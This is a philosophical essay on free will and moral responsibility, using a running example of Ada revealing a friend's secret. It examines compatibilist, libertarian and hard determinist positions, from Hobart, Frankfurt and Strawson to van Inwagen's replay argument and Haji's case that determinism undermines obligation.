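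Hobart's *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It* (1934) made the same argument more boldly. Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson Miller. He argued that any exceptions to determinism would take freedom away, though he did not claim that determinism is true in every detail. When Ada reproaches herself, she thinks "how selfish of me", and so attributes to herself a trait that produced the act. If nothing about her had produced it, her decision would be like one that "a freakish demon" had put into her mind, or as if her legs had suddenly carried her somewhere she did not want to go. Libertarians want Ada to be the author of her act, and Hobart thought this means that her act was determined by what she is.

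He answered the complaint that nobody makes his own character: "He did not make his character; no, but he made his acts." An apple tree bears apples even though the earth bore the tree, and a river does not need water that came into existence at its source. These comparisons show that an act can be Ada's even though she herself has causes. They do not show that she deserves to suffer for it, since nobody morally blames a tree for bearing sour apples.

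Hobart's best argument is that we can predict what someone will do without denying that she is free. Suppose you are alone in a room with £1,000 that belongs to someone else and could take it unseen. If a friend says he is sure you will leave it alone, he has not insulted you or denied that you are free. He would come closer to insulting you if he said that, because you are free, he had no idea what you would do. For Hobart, when we call someone trustworthy, we are already predicting her conduct. So Ben can confidently expect Ada to keep silent without thinking of her as a machine.

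### What "could have" means

Hobart also insisted that a determined person could have done otherwise, in the weak sense of "can". On his account, Ada could have decided to keep quiet, because she would have made that decision if she had preferred it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this account failed decisively because of cases like the woman with the phobia of water. Hobart made an exception for "certain morbid states" but did not explain which states are morbid or why they matter.

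More recent compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Smith, try to fill this gap. They look for the basis of an ability in a person, and ask what she would do in many other situations if that basis stayed the same and nothing interfered with it. The woman with the phobia would stay out of the water in nearly all of them. Ada, who has kept plenty of secrets, would often keep quiet, so on this account she was able to keep quiet at the party too. The account gives a principled way to decide which differences in the past count, but it still describes only a weak ability. Christian List defends alternatives at the level of psychology instead of physics. Many compatibilists, however, have stopped trying to show that Ada had alternatives.

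### Acting without alternatives

They follow Harry Frankfurt, who argued in 1969 against the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise. In Frankfurt's story, a man named Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and is ready to interfere if necessary. The story might go as follows with Ada in Jones's place.

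Black wants Ben's secret to come out, but he would prefer Ada to tell it without his intervention. He has secretly found a way to monitor and control her brain. If she shows any sign that she is about to keep quiet, he will make her decide to tell. She shows no such sign. She tells the secret to get a laugh, just as she would have if Black had never existed, and he does nothing.

Ada could not have kept quiet, but it would be strange to excuse her because of Black, who did nothing. Frankfurt proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible if she acted *only because* she could not have done otherwise. This principle explains why "I couldn't help it" is often a good excuse. It does not excuse Ada, because Black was not part of the reason she told.

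But Black must have a sign to watch for, such as a blush, so Ada could at least have blushed. John Martin Fischer called this sort of remaining alternative a "flicker of freedom". Defenders of the old principle argue that Ada is responsible because of this flicker. Fischer replies that it is too slight to make her responsible. It is hard to see how the mere possibility of an involuntary blush could make her responsible for telling.

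David Widerker, Robert Kane and Carl Ginet raised a more serious problem, about how the blush is connected to the decision. If the absence of a blush guarantees that Ada will decide to tell, then something before her decision determined it. An incompatibilist will not agree that she is responsible in that case, because the dispute is about whether someone can be responsible for a determined decision. If the absence of a blush does not guarantee this, she might still have decided to keep quiet, so she had an alternative.

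Frankfurt's defenders have rewritten the story to avoid this dilemma. Suppose that Ada can decide to keep quiet only if she first thinks seriously about how Ben would feel. Nothing determines whether she has that thought, and having it would not guarantee that she kept quiet, but it would make Black step in. She never has it. She therefore has no opportunity to decide to keep quiet, and no earlier cause determines that she tells. This case seems better, and Ada still seems blameworthy.

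Michael Otsuka offers incompatibilists a different principle, that a person is to blame only if she could have behaved in a way that would have left her blameless. Ada passes this test even in the rewritten story. If she had stopped to think about Ben, Black would have taken over, and the telling would have been his fault. But if determinism is true, she could not have stopped to think, in the strong sense of "can". An incompatibilist can therefore agree with Frankfurt about Black and still excuse everyone in a deterministic world.

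The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear winner in this debate. It also describes a second incompatibilist argument, that determinism prevents anyone from being the ultimate source of her actions. Frankfurt's cases do not address this argument, but they do support shifting the question from what else Ada could have done to how she came to do what she did.

### Responsiveness to reasons

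Fischer and Mark Ravizza made that change in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They distinguish regulative control, the power both to do something and to refrain, from guidance control, which concerns only how a person does what she does. Suppose a learner in a car with dual controls steers to the right. The instructor also wants to go right, so he leaves his own wheel alone, but he would have taken over if she had steered any other way. She could not have made the car go anywhere else, but she still guided it to the right. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for responsibility.

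A person has guidance control if her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a reflex. To test whether it is responsive to reasons, we imagine the same process in situations with different reasons. Black's interference would be a different process, so it does not count against Ada's having guidance control.

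Moderate responsiveness has two parts, receptivity to reasons and reactivity to them, and the first is more demanding. The process must be regularly receptive, which means that the person would recognise good reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. If she would keep quiet for a £10 bribe but could see no reason to do so for £1,000, something would be wrong with her grasp of reasons. The process need only be weakly reactive, which means that in at least one possible situation where it operates, she has sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza require only one such situation because they think a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

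A heroin addict whose craving is literally irresistible may see that his daughter is watching and that the police are at the door, and inject anyway. He recognises reasons not to inject, but no reason would stop him, so he is not responsible for injecting, although he may be responsible for having started. An addict who would wait until the police had gone can be responsible, even though he finds it very hard to stop, because the process that leads him to inject reacts to at least one reason.

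This second verdict may be too harsh. Alfred Mele describes a man so afraid of open spaces that he has not left his house for ten years. He would not go out even for his daughter's wedding, but he would run out if the house caught fire. He passes the test, yet few people would blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that the fire would set off a different process, but they would then have to say when two processes are the same, and they offer no general rule.

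Ada is an easier case. At the party she knew that telling would hurt Ben, and she would have kept quiet if his sister had been in the room. When she talked to the nurse while waking from the anaesthetic, she might have said the same words whoever was at the bedside. This is why she is responsible for the first disclosure and not the second, though determinism, if true, applies equally to both.

The other requirement is that the mechanism be the agent's own, and whether it is depends on her history. A person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually as she grows up. To do this, she has to meet three conditions.

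1. She sees herself as an agent whose choices have effects in the world.
2. She accepts that other people may fairly resent her, or be grateful to her, for how she acts.
3. She bases these beliefs about herself on suitable evidence.

Smith had no chance to do this with the chip in his brain. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* lists manipulation cases as a problem for both Fischer's view and Frankfurt's.

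As a hard determinist, Ada denies that anyone deserves resentment, so she seems to fail the second condition. But it would be absurd if people could escape blame by coming to believe in hard determinism. A defender of the account could say that the condition concerns how Ada treats herself and others in practice, not her theory of desert. She apologises when she is late and is annoyed with herself when she forgets a birthday. This reading correctly counts Ada as responsible, but it weakens the requirement that she accept her own responsibility.

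### Resentment and the objective attitude

The second condition owes much to P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, who thought that both sides had misunderstood what responsibility is. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) he described what he called reactive attitudes, our feelings in response to other people's good or ill will. A stranger who treads on Ben's hand by accident may hurt him just as much as one who does it out of contempt, but Ben has reason to resent only the contempt. We respond to good will with gratitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds indignation, which we feel on behalf of others, and guilt, which we feel about ourselves. For Strawson, to hold someone responsible for a wrong is to be prone to feelings like these.

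Someone who is open to such feelings towards a person takes the participant attitude to her. Someone who takes the objective attitude instead sees her as someone to manage, cure or train. Ben could take the objective attitude to Ada and still fear her, pity her or even love her in some way, but he could not resent her, be grateful to her or really quarrel with her. He could rely on her as he relies on a lock, but to trust her he would have to take the participant attitude.

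Strawson distinguished two kinds of excuse. If Ada did not know that a microphone was on, Ben sees that she meant no harm and still regards her as an ordinary friend. If she is three years old or severely psychotic, he puts his resentment aside because she cannot yet, or cannot now, take part in ordinary relationships. Determinism does not give everybody either kind of excuse, since it does not imply that nobody ever acts from ill will or that ordinary adults are incapable of such relationships.

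Strawson added that we could not give up the participant attitude altogether even if we believed in determinism. Ben might take the objective attitude for an afternoon, perhaps because he is tired of feeling hurt, but he could not live like that with everyone. If we did have the choice, Strawson thought, we ought to make it by asking what human life would gain or lose. Hume had made a similar point about philosophical theories. A man robbed of a large sum is no less upset if he believes that everything is for the best in the universe as a whole, and Hume saw no reason why his moral resentment should fade either.

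People cannot stop feeling resentment, but this does not show that anyone deserves it. A feeling can persist even if it is unwarranted, just as a stick half in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Strawson might reply that he was describing a practice that needs no outside justification. But that practice includes dropping resentment when we discover a good excuse, and hard determinists argue that determinism excuses everyone.

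Paul Russell objects to the argument about excuses, arguing that we excuse the psychotic person because she lacks certain capacities, not because she is unusual. If a disease destroyed those capacities in everyone, everyone would have an excuse. So the question is whether determinism takes away a capacity that matters. Determinism leaves people able to understand reasons and act on them, and removes only the ability to do otherwise in the strong sense. Strawson's observations about our feelings do not settle whether blame requires that ability.

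He may also have exaggerated what we would lose. Ben could give up resentment and still be hurt, protest, accept an apology and love his friends, as Pereboom recommends. He would hardly be treating Ada as a patient if he did all this.

### Control and desert

Hard determinists can accept much of what these compatibilists say about control. They can agree that Ada acted from her own character, that she would have responded to some other reasons, and that her friends cannot help resenting her. Pereboom built his four cases so that Plum has the control compatibilists ask for, and he still denies that Plum deserves blame in the basic sense. Hard determinists object that compatibilists have described a real and useful difference between Ada at the party and Ada under anaesthetic, and then assumed that this difference makes her deserve to suffer.

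Some compatibilists reject retribution. Hobart said that he could not accept the theory that it is fitting in itself to make wrongdoers suffer. He wanted justice to secure restitution, stop the offender from reoffending and deter others. He also thought, much as d'Holbach did, that society may punish people only if it has first treated them justly. A hard determinist could probably accept all of this apart from the word "desert".

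Other compatibilists do defend basic desert. For them, deserving blame depends on whether Ada knew what she was doing and could respond to the reasons against it. They see no reason to require more, since an undetermined event in her brain would not make her more deserving of blame, as hard incompatibilists agree, and nobody could meet Galen Strawson's demand that she should have chosen her own character.

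Compatibilists can also point out that what Ada deserves may be quite modest. Even in the earlier case where Ben has moved abroad and no good can come of blaming her, she would feel guilty if she understood what she had done to him, and it seems right that she should. Hobart describes a man fiercely reproaching himself and asks whether it would relieve him to hear that he did not create himself. Hobart thinks the man would find the remark irrelevant and frivolous.

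A hard determinist can reply that only Ada's understanding of what she did matters, and that the pain is just how such understanding usually feels. On this view, nothing of value would be missing if she understood it just as clearly without suffering. Many people would disagree, because they would suspect that someone who felt no pain had not really understood. The compatibilist therefore has a good case for guilt, but a much weaker one for punishment that helps nobody. The fact that Ada would have kept quiet if Ben's sister had been in the room is not a good enough reason to lock her up for a year if doing so would help nobody.

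## Libertarianism: duty needs an open future

Compatibilists can say that Ada was able to keep quiet at the party, because she would have kept quiet if Ben's sister had been in the room. Libertarians answer that his sister was not there, and that if determinism is true, Ada could not have kept quiet in the strong sense of "can", and it makes no sense to tell her afterwards that she ought to have. Bishop Bramhall thought it unjust for a law to forbid what people cannot avoid, and later libertarians said much the same about duty.

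Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares someone making a decision to a traveller hesitating at a fork in the road. In his example, Jane is deciding whether to tell all or go on deceiving people, and she has free will on this occasion if she is able to take either road. He concludes from his consequence argument that determinism would leave only one road open. Older libertarians were surer that people have duties than of any theory about causes, so they usually started from duty and inferred that more than one road must be open.

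### Kant's gallows and turnspit

Immanuel Kant drew this inference in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He imagines a man who claims that he cannot resist his lust when the opportunity arises. The man would obviously resist it if he knew he would be hanged outside the house immediately afterwards. Kant then supposes that the man's prince orders him to give false evidence against an honest person, and threatens him with the same punishment if he refuses. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he will admit at once that he could. Kant says the man knows that he can refuse because he knows that he ought to.

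The first half of the story resembles d'Holbach's poisoned fountain because one strong desire checks another. In the second half, the man's strongest desire is to stay alive, which gives him a motive to lie, but he still judges that he could tell the truth.

Kant knew the compatibilist reply that an act is free if its causes lie inside the agent, and called it a wretched subterfuge. A turnspit, a device for rotating meat over a fire, also moves by itself once someone has wound it up. A compatibilist will say that people differ from turnspits because they respond to reasons, while a turnspit would keep turning even if the meat burned. Kant had considered something like this, and thought it made no difference whether matter drove the machine or ideas did, as in Leibniz's "spiritual automaton". If earlier events made a theft inevitable, and those events are no longer in the thief's power when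 he acts, Kant could not see how the thief ought to have left the goods alone.

The man's answer about the prince shows that he believes he could refuse, but people are sometimes wrong about what they can do. He might also mean only that he would refuse if he cared more about honesty, which is the weak "can". Kant replies that our awareness of duty is more certain than anything we could use to prove or disprove it. His reply won't persuade someone who doubts that anyone has duties. It is a greater problem for Ada, who wants to give up desert but keep duty.

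Unlike most libertarians, Kant accepted that every action in time has earlier causes. He claimed that if we knew enough about a man's mind, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse. He located freedom outside time, in the person as she is in herself. On this view, Ben could predict Ada's silence perfectly and still regard it as free. But it is hard to see how a choice outside time could be Ada's choice to tell a story at a particular party, and most later libertarians have wanted the open choice to occur when the person acts.

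### Reid on active power

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher and minister, defended this kind of freedom in *Essays on the Active Powers of Man*, published in the same year as Kant's book. Reid thought that only agents are causes in the strict sense. Laws of nature describe the order of events but do not cause them. An agent has active power over her own will, and the power to do something always includes the power not to do it. If Ada had no power to keep quiet, she was not exercising her power when she told. Her motives influenced her as a friend's advice might, and she still had to decide whether to follow them.

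Reid pointed out that we take this power for granted whenever we deliberate, make a resolution or give our word. He thought a promise would be a fraud if the person making it did not believe she would have the power to keep it. He added that every promise has the implied condition that the promiser stays alive and keeps the powers God has given her.

Philosophers still disagree about what a person must believe in order to deliberate. According to *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet held that anyone who deliberates is committed to believing in libertarian free will, while Daniel Dennett and Tomis Kapitan held that the future need only be open as far as the person knows. The second view seems enough to explain deliberation. Someone can sensibly weigh up two jobs even if the past has settled which she will take, as long as she doesn't know which.

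### James on regret

William James argued from regret in *The Dilemma of Determinism*, using a murder in Brockton, Massachusetts, as his example. A man had shot his wife in a lonely place. As she lay on the ground, she asked whether he had done it on purpose. He said no, then killed her with a rock.

James argued that to regret the murder is to judge that something else ought to have happened instead. A determinist believes that nothing else could have happened, so she must think that the world was bound to contain something that ought not to be there. James called this view pessimism. The determinist might escape it by deciding that the murder was for the best in some larger scheme, but then our regret is a mistake. Since the regret was as inevitable as the murder, the world was still bound to contain a mistake that ought not to be there.

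A determinist can reply that we also regret earthquakes, which nobody could have prevented. But when we say that an earthquake ought not to have happened, we mean only that things would have been better without it. We mean more when we say that the husband ought not to have killed his wife, and James thought this extra meaning required that the husband could have acted differently. James said he could not prove that people have free will, but he recommended the view that, to him, made better sense of moral life.

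The lecture also contains a thought experiment that later philosophers used against James. He asked his audience to imagine that he walks home by Divinity Avenue, and that the powers governing the universe then erase ten minutes and put him back at the door with everything exactly as before. This time he takes Oxford Street. James claimed that nobody comparing the two walks could tell which one determinism had made impossible, because each would look equally reasonable. He also denied that "chance" is a frightening word, since calling an event chance, he said, only means that nothing else guarantees it.

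### Kane's self-forming choices

Robert Kane, an American philosopher, argued in *The Significance of Free Will* (1996) that if duty and blame need open choices, a life must contain only a fairly small number of them. Martin Luther is supposed to have said, when he broke with the Church, that he could do no other. Kane is willing to believe him, but thinks Luther can still be responsible, provided that earlier undetermined choices helped to make him someone who could do no other. Kane calls these earlier choices self-forming actions.

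Kane's main example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She thinks she should stop to help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career. In Kane's developed account, she tries to make both choices at once, and the conflict creates indeterminacy in her brain, so neither effort is certain to succeed. Whichever succeeds, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table to break it. Even if an undetermined event in his nerves might have weakened the blow, he cannot blame the broken glass on chance.

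Kane's account also offers a reply to Galen Strawson's regress. The businesswoman does not need still earlier values to choose from, because she already has both sets and makes one prevail by choosing.

The comparison with the table is less helpful than it seems, because the man is trying to do only one thing, though he may fail. The worry about the businesswoman is whether she controls which of the two incompatible things she is trying to do succeeds.

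### The replay argument

Van Inwagen pressed that worry in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000), with a much longer version of James's experiment. Alice must choose between lying and telling the truth. She freely tells the truth, and nothing determined that she would. A thousand times, God then returns the universe to its exact state a minute earlier and lets it run again. Van Inwagen imagines that the proportions of truths and lies settle near one half. Counting the original occasion, Alice might have told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times.

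Van Inwagen argued that someone watching God repeatedly replay Alice's choice would come to think that the result of the next replay was a matter of chance. Speaks (2009) explains in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories* that the same must be true of her first choice, because whether it was random cannot depend on what God does afterwards. It is therefore hard to see how telling the truth was up to Alice.

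One response is to question whether the proportions would settle. Pruss (2022) lists three possible results: the proportion of one choice settles somewhere between 0 and 1, every choice is the same, or the proportion keeps changing. If Alice told the truth every time, we would begin to doubt that she could have lied. Lara Buchak has argued that free acts may have no definite probability, in which case the proportion might never settle. Van Inwagen's argument could then no longer rely on a stable proportion, but Alice would not seem any more in control if the proportion kept changing.

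Kane raised a different objection. If Alice's effort was itself indeterminate, he argued, we cannot rewind to exactly the same situation, because "exactly the same" has no definite meaning for such efforts. In *Can Libertarians Make Promises?*, Mele (2004) cites this claim and his own earlier argument that it would not help Kane even if true.

Laura Ekstrom, like James, thinks the problem comes from the word "chance". If it means only that the act had a probability below 1, then Alice's truthfulness was a matter of chance, but libertarians never thought this made an act unfree. If it means that something happened without intention or purpose, then chance does exclude freedom, but Alice acted on purpose. Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, replies with an argument that doesn't use the word.

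Shabo's three-step argument uses the case of Clara, who can accept a bet by turning a key on a machine, which then lights a red or a white lamp at random. Without her knowledge, scientists have put a second device in her head. Half the time, the device works and scrambles her deliberation, giving her an even chance of turning the key or leaving it. The other half of the time, it fails and she decides for herself in the way libertarians describe, again with even odds.

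1. Once Clara has turned the key, it is not up to her which lamp lights.
2. When the device works, it is no more up to her what she chooses than which lamp lights.
3. When the device fails, it is no more up to her what she chooses than when it works.

If all three are true, none of Clara's undetermined choices is up to her. Libertarians will want to reject the third, since Clara acts on her own reasons only when the device fails. Shabo replies that she had reasons on both sides, and that acting on one set does not make it up to her which set she acted on. This is a fair challenge, but it is unclear what would answer it, because if something about Clara had settled in advance which reasons she would act on, her choice would not have been open.

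Another answer, from Reid's followers, is that Alice herself causes her choice, and no earlier event does. Van Inwagen ran the replays again on this assumption. In some of them Alice causes the brain events that lead to telling the truth, and in others she causes the ones that lead to lying. Her next choice still looks like a matter of chance. Babakhanian (2024), in *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism*, reaches the same result for two modern readings of Thomas Aquinas. One reading leaves open what the intellect will judge best to do, and the other leaves open whether the will assents to that judgment. On either reading, watching the replays would not make the next choice look more like Alice's doing.

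Van Inwagen still thinks that free will certainly exists and that there must be a mistake in the replay argument, but he admits that he can't find it. Philosophers call this position mysterianism. It does little to help Ada understand what an open future would add to the control that compatibilists already grant her.

### A promise at 0.57

Van Inwagen supported his point about agents as causes with a case very close to Ada's. He imagines that he knows a damaging secret about a friend. He also knows, perhaps because God has told him, that the present can continue in exactly two ways, with an objective probability of 0.43 that he will reveal the secret to the press and 0.57 that he will keep silent. His friend would like him to promise to keep silent. Van Inwagen reasons roughly as follows.

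1. He knows that there is a 0.43 chance that he will tell.
2. Knowing this, he is not in a position to promise to keep silent.
3. If he believed that he was able to keep silent, he would be in a position to promise it, since a promiser needs no more than that belief.
4. So he should not believe that he is able to keep silent.

He thinks it would make no difference if he himself were the cause of whatever he did. He later built a test for defective promises on the same link between promising and ability. As Mele remarks, this view is surprising for a libertarian because it implies that people who know they are free cannot sincerely promise to do something freely.

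The second line is plausible. If Ada said, "I promise, but there is a 43 percent chance that I'll tell the newspapers", Ben would hardly feel that he had her word. Making a promise might change the odds, but we can suppose the 43 percent already includes this effect.

Mele's reply challenges the third line by distinguishing being able to do something from being in a position to promise it. A darts player who hits the bullseye one time in three is able to hit it, and does so intentionally when she succeeds, but she would be foolish to promise it. According to Kittle's *How (Not) To Think About the Sense of 'Able'* (2021), Mele thought that even 98 percent reliability might not be enough for a promise if the failures came from inside the agent, for example from tiny muscle spasms. It would not follow that the agent lacked free will.

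Kittle adds a case adapted from Kane. Ron is partly paralysed, and when he tries to move his right arm he succeeds about one time in ten. When his enemy leans over the hospital bed to taunt him, Ron tries to kill him with a blow and, to his own surprise, succeeds. He had perhaps a 4 percent chance of killing him, so he could not have promised to do it, yet he seems clearly responsible for the death.

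These examples show that the third line is false as a general rule. But the darts player and Ron have both made up their minds, and may fail only through poor control of an arm. Van Inwagen's man would almost certainly keep silent if he tried, and the 0.43 is the chance that he will decide to tell. This gives a good explanation of Mele's distinction in his case. A sincere promise normally expresses an intention, and someone who knows that he may well decide the other way has not really formed one, even if he is able to do what he would be promising.

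Mele's distinction does not answer the replay argument. Ron's case shows that a person can be responsible for the result of a decision even when that result was unlikely. Alice's case raises doubts about the decision itself, and the unreliability of a person's arms has no bearing on those doubts. Kittle's own view makes the problem more pressing, because he holds that an agent is responsible for an act only if she could very reliably have refrained from it. If van Inwagen's man tells, it is unclear whether he had that ability. He would very probably have kept silent if he had tried, but the chance that he would try was little better than even. A libertarian who wants to blame him has to say which of these probabilities matters.

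### When the chance of silence is 0.99

Suppose God instead reports a higher chance of silence, 0.99. In a thousand replays, the man would reveal the secret about ten times. Most people would now let him promise. Ordinary promises, such as a promise to arrive on time by train, are often no safer.

The replay argument, however, is as strong as before. When he tells in only ten replays, the telling looks no more up to him than it did when he told in 430. If raising the number of replays where he doesn't tell puts him in a position to promise without making his control any clearer, then being in a position to promise is a poor test of control.

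The source of the last 1 percent also matters. Reid's implied condition covers a promiser who has a stroke, but not one who changes her mind. If Ada promises silence "unless I decide to tell", she has promised nothing. She can still promise sincerely while knowing she might weaken, provided she treats the weakness as a danger and takes precautions, such as refusing a third glass of wine.

Ben should also ask whether 0.99 is Ada's chance of keeping quiet at one party or for the whole year she promised. If it is her chance at one party, and the parties are independent, her chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Her chance of getting through 56 is 0.99 to the power of 56, or about 0.57, which is van Inwagen's original figure. To have a 0.99 chance of getting through all 56, she would need a chance of about 0.9998 at each.

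### Reliability from character

A person whose future was open at fifteen can still be that reliable at thirty, because people with settled characters do not decide afresh at every party. Suppose that Ada gave away a friend's secret at fifteen, was horrified by the result, and then kept quiet on several occasions when she badly wanted to speak. On Kane's account, those could have been self-forming choices. By thirty she might hardly notice the temptation, and her chance of staying silent at any given party might be as close to 1 as Ben could wish.

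Van Inwagen once went further, arguing that people are rarely able to do otherwise even if determinism is false (discussed in Fischer and Ravizza 1992, *When the Will Is Free*). He held that nobody can do what she considers morally indefensible, or what she very much wants not to do and has no desire to do. When one action strikes her as the obvious thing to do, she can do nothing else. She can do otherwise only when she is choosing between options she is indifferent between, between duty and inclination, or between values she cannot compare. If he is right and Ada finds betrayal morally indefensible, she cannot betray Ben. Fischer and Ravizza deny that incompatibilists have to accept this, because incompatibilism can be defended without the transfer rule Beta, on which van Inwagen relies.

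Even on van Inwagen's strict view, Ada could be responsible for what she does. His *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025) defends the principle that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have acted otherwise on some occasion, though not necessarily at the time of the act. Luther could therefore have been responsible for his stand even if he could not have done otherwise when he took it.

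Earlier free choices can therefore make Ada reliable enough to promise, but it is less clear that they can make her deserve credit for being reliable. Mele considers the suggestion that we may blame someone for a bad decision because his past free decisions shaped his character and so made it likely, and points out that the same worry arises about those past decisions. If God replayed Ada's life from the age of fifteen, she might become discreet in some replays and a gossip in others. Ben can ignore this when he judges how far to rely on her, because his friend is the Ada who became discreet, but it matters a good deal if he wants to say that she deserves more praise than the Ada who became a gossip.

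In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele suggested that responsibility could build up gradually. A small child's first free decisions are largely a matter of luck, and she deserves very little praise or blame for them, but they affect the odds of her later decisions, and she can learn from the results. This is a sensible description of growing up, but it explains basic desert only if many small amounts of luck can produce something that one large amount could not, and Galen Strawson would surely say they can't.

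The gossip's case is also a problem for the claim that duty needs an open future. Suppose years of indulgence have left her with no desire to keep secrets, so that on van Inwagen's strict view she can no longer keep one. If people are obliged to do only what they can do in the strong sense, she has no duty to keep quiet at the party, though a friend still struggling with temptation would have one. A libertarian can say that she neglected an earlier duty not to become like this. That may explain why we blame her, but Ben would want to say that she ought to keep quiet now.

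## Whether a determined agent can have duties

If determinism is true and "can" has its strong sense, Ada could no more have kept quiet at the party than the hardened gossip could. She was willing to give up blame, but she still thinks she ought to keep Ben's secret. Ishtiyaque Haji has argued since the 1990s that determinism threatens this belief too. His argument applies to duties of every kind, so we can set Ada's promise aside for now. Telling would hurt Ben, and most people would say this alone gives her a duty to keep quiet.

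### Duty and blame come apart

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Haji's latest book treats judgements of responsibility as mainly about agents and judgements of duty as mainly about acts. A person can therefore break a duty through an innocent slip without deserving blame, for example if Ada speaks near a microphone she doesn't know is on.

Someone can also deserve blame without having failed in a duty. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, imagines a person who decides not to rescue a drowning child because he doesn't like getting wet. Unknown to him, there are sharks in the water, so he could not have saved the child. Vranas thinks the person is to blame for his decision but had no duty to rescue the child. His claim, like Haji's argument, is about objective duties, which depend on the facts and not on what the person had reason to believe.

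A hard determinist may therefore seem able to give up blame and keep duty. Saul Smilansky divides ordinary morality into a part about what people ought to do and an "accountancy" part about how others ought to react to them, and holds that hard determinism undermines only the accountancy. Vilhauer objects that Smilansky does not explain how this fits with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

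### Why "ought" might imply "can"

Vranas opens his defence of the principle with a student who promised to hand in a paper by nine in the morning. She went to the cinema instead of writing it, and at 8:57 she has nothing to hand in. Her professor insists that she still has a duty to hand it in by nine. She answers that she can't, so she has no such duty. Vranas thinks the student is right about this, although the professor seems to get the better of the exchange.

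1. If someone has a duty to do something, she has a reason to do it.
2. If she has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of hers.
3. If something is a potential action of hers, she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it.
4. So if she has a duty to do something, she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it.

Vranas treats line 3 as a definition and expects more resistance to line 2.

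The professor objects that the principle would let people escape duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them. Vranas replies that a duty does lapse when someone becomes unable to fulfil it, but that a new one usually replaces it. Suppose you promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but you lost it abroad yesterday. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy. You ought to buy it and give it to your friend. If you still had a duty to return the lost copy, you would have a duty to give her both, and you plainly don't. The original duty must therefore have lapsed before nine.

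The same reasoning changes what we should say about Ada and the nurse. If Ada had no control over what she said as she came round from the anaesthetic, her duty to keep quiet lapsed for those few minutes. Once awake, she might have a new duty to warn Ben.

The student doesn't escape criticism either, because she could have written the paper the evening before. But if determinism is true, she could not, in the strong sense of "can", have written it then or at any earlier time. Paul Saka used hard determinism to object to the principle. He argued that if hard determinism is even possible, there could be a world where people can do only what they actually do. The principle would then imply that everyone in that world does everything she ought to do. Saka thought this impossible, because any murderer fails in a duty not to murder. Vranas answers that there could be a world with no murderers,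 where everyone behaves perfectly. This answers the objection as Saka put it, but a deterministic world with murderers is a harder case, because if "can" has its strong sense, the principle implies that even the murderers failed in no duty.

### Haji's argument

Haji accepts that implication and goes further. His *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness* (2021) reaches the conclusion by these steps.

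1. If a person ought to do something, she can do it, and if she ought to refrain from something, she can refrain from it.
2. An act is impermissible for her exactly when she ought to refrain from it.
3. So an act is impermissible for her only if she can avoid it. (From lines 1 and 2.)
4. If determinism is true, nobody can ever avoid doing what she does.
5. So if determinism is true, nothing is impermissible.

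Haji bases line 4 on van Inwagen's consequence argument. He then argues that nothing is obligatory either, because if Ada had a duty to keep quiet, it would be impermissible for her to tell. He also denies that anything is permissible. If Ada is permitted to tell, then either she has a duty to tell, which he has ruled out, or she may choose between telling and keeping quiet, which requires that she be able to do either. So his argument does not imply that people may do as they like. He calls acts that are neither required, permitted nor forbidden "amoral".

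He then extends his argument from duty back to blame. Many philosophers think people deserve blame only for impermissible acts. If so, nobody in a deterministic world deserves blame for anything. Vranas rejects this link between blame and impermissibility. He describes someone who has every reason to believe that pushing a button at midnight will prevent two trains from colliding, and who inexcusably forgets to push it. The button was broken, so the person never had an objective duty to push it, but is still to blame.

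A natural repair is that people deserve blame only for what they *believe* is impermissible. Haji replies that in a deterministic world all such beliefs would be false. He imagines an "enlightened" deterministic world, where nobody holds them, and concludes that nobody there could deserve blame. On this view, Ada could deserve blame for telling only because she mistakenly thought it was wrong. If she had read Haji beforehand and agreed with him, she would have been blameless. It is hard to believe that reading philosophy could excuse her, which is some reason to doubt either the repaired principle or the argument that led to it.

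Haji also uses the argument against alternatives to retribution such as the quarantine model, on which it is permissible for the state to detain dangerous offenders even though they deserve no blame. If nothing is permissible in a deterministic world, the model loses its justification along with retribution.

### Able to comply and able not to

Line 5 does not follow from the earlier lines, which show only that nobody in a deterministic world ever *does* anything impermissible. Suppose Ada keeps quiet at the party. She has avoided telling, so she was able to avoid it, and it is consistent with line 3 that telling was impermissible. She may therefore have had a duty to keep quiet, and fulfilled it.

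To remove this duty as well, Haji needs the further principle that a person ought to do something only if she is also able *not* to do it. His main argument is symmetry. If forbidden acts must be avoidable, he sees no reason why required acts should be different.

With the symmetry claim, whatever Ada does, she has no duty to keep quiet. Without it, she has the duty if she keeps quiet, but not if she tells. People in a deterministic world could then fulfil duties but never fail in them. This is also strange, because Ben cares about Ada's duty mainly in case she is tempted to break it.

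Elzein, in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation*, rejects the symmetry claim. She could not bring herself to mutilate a healthy child, even for money, and doubts that this frees her from the duty not to. It may mean she deserves no praise for refraining, but praise is a separate matter from duty. In her view, "ought" implies "can" because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible. Demanding what someone will inevitably do may be pointless, but it requires very little of them.

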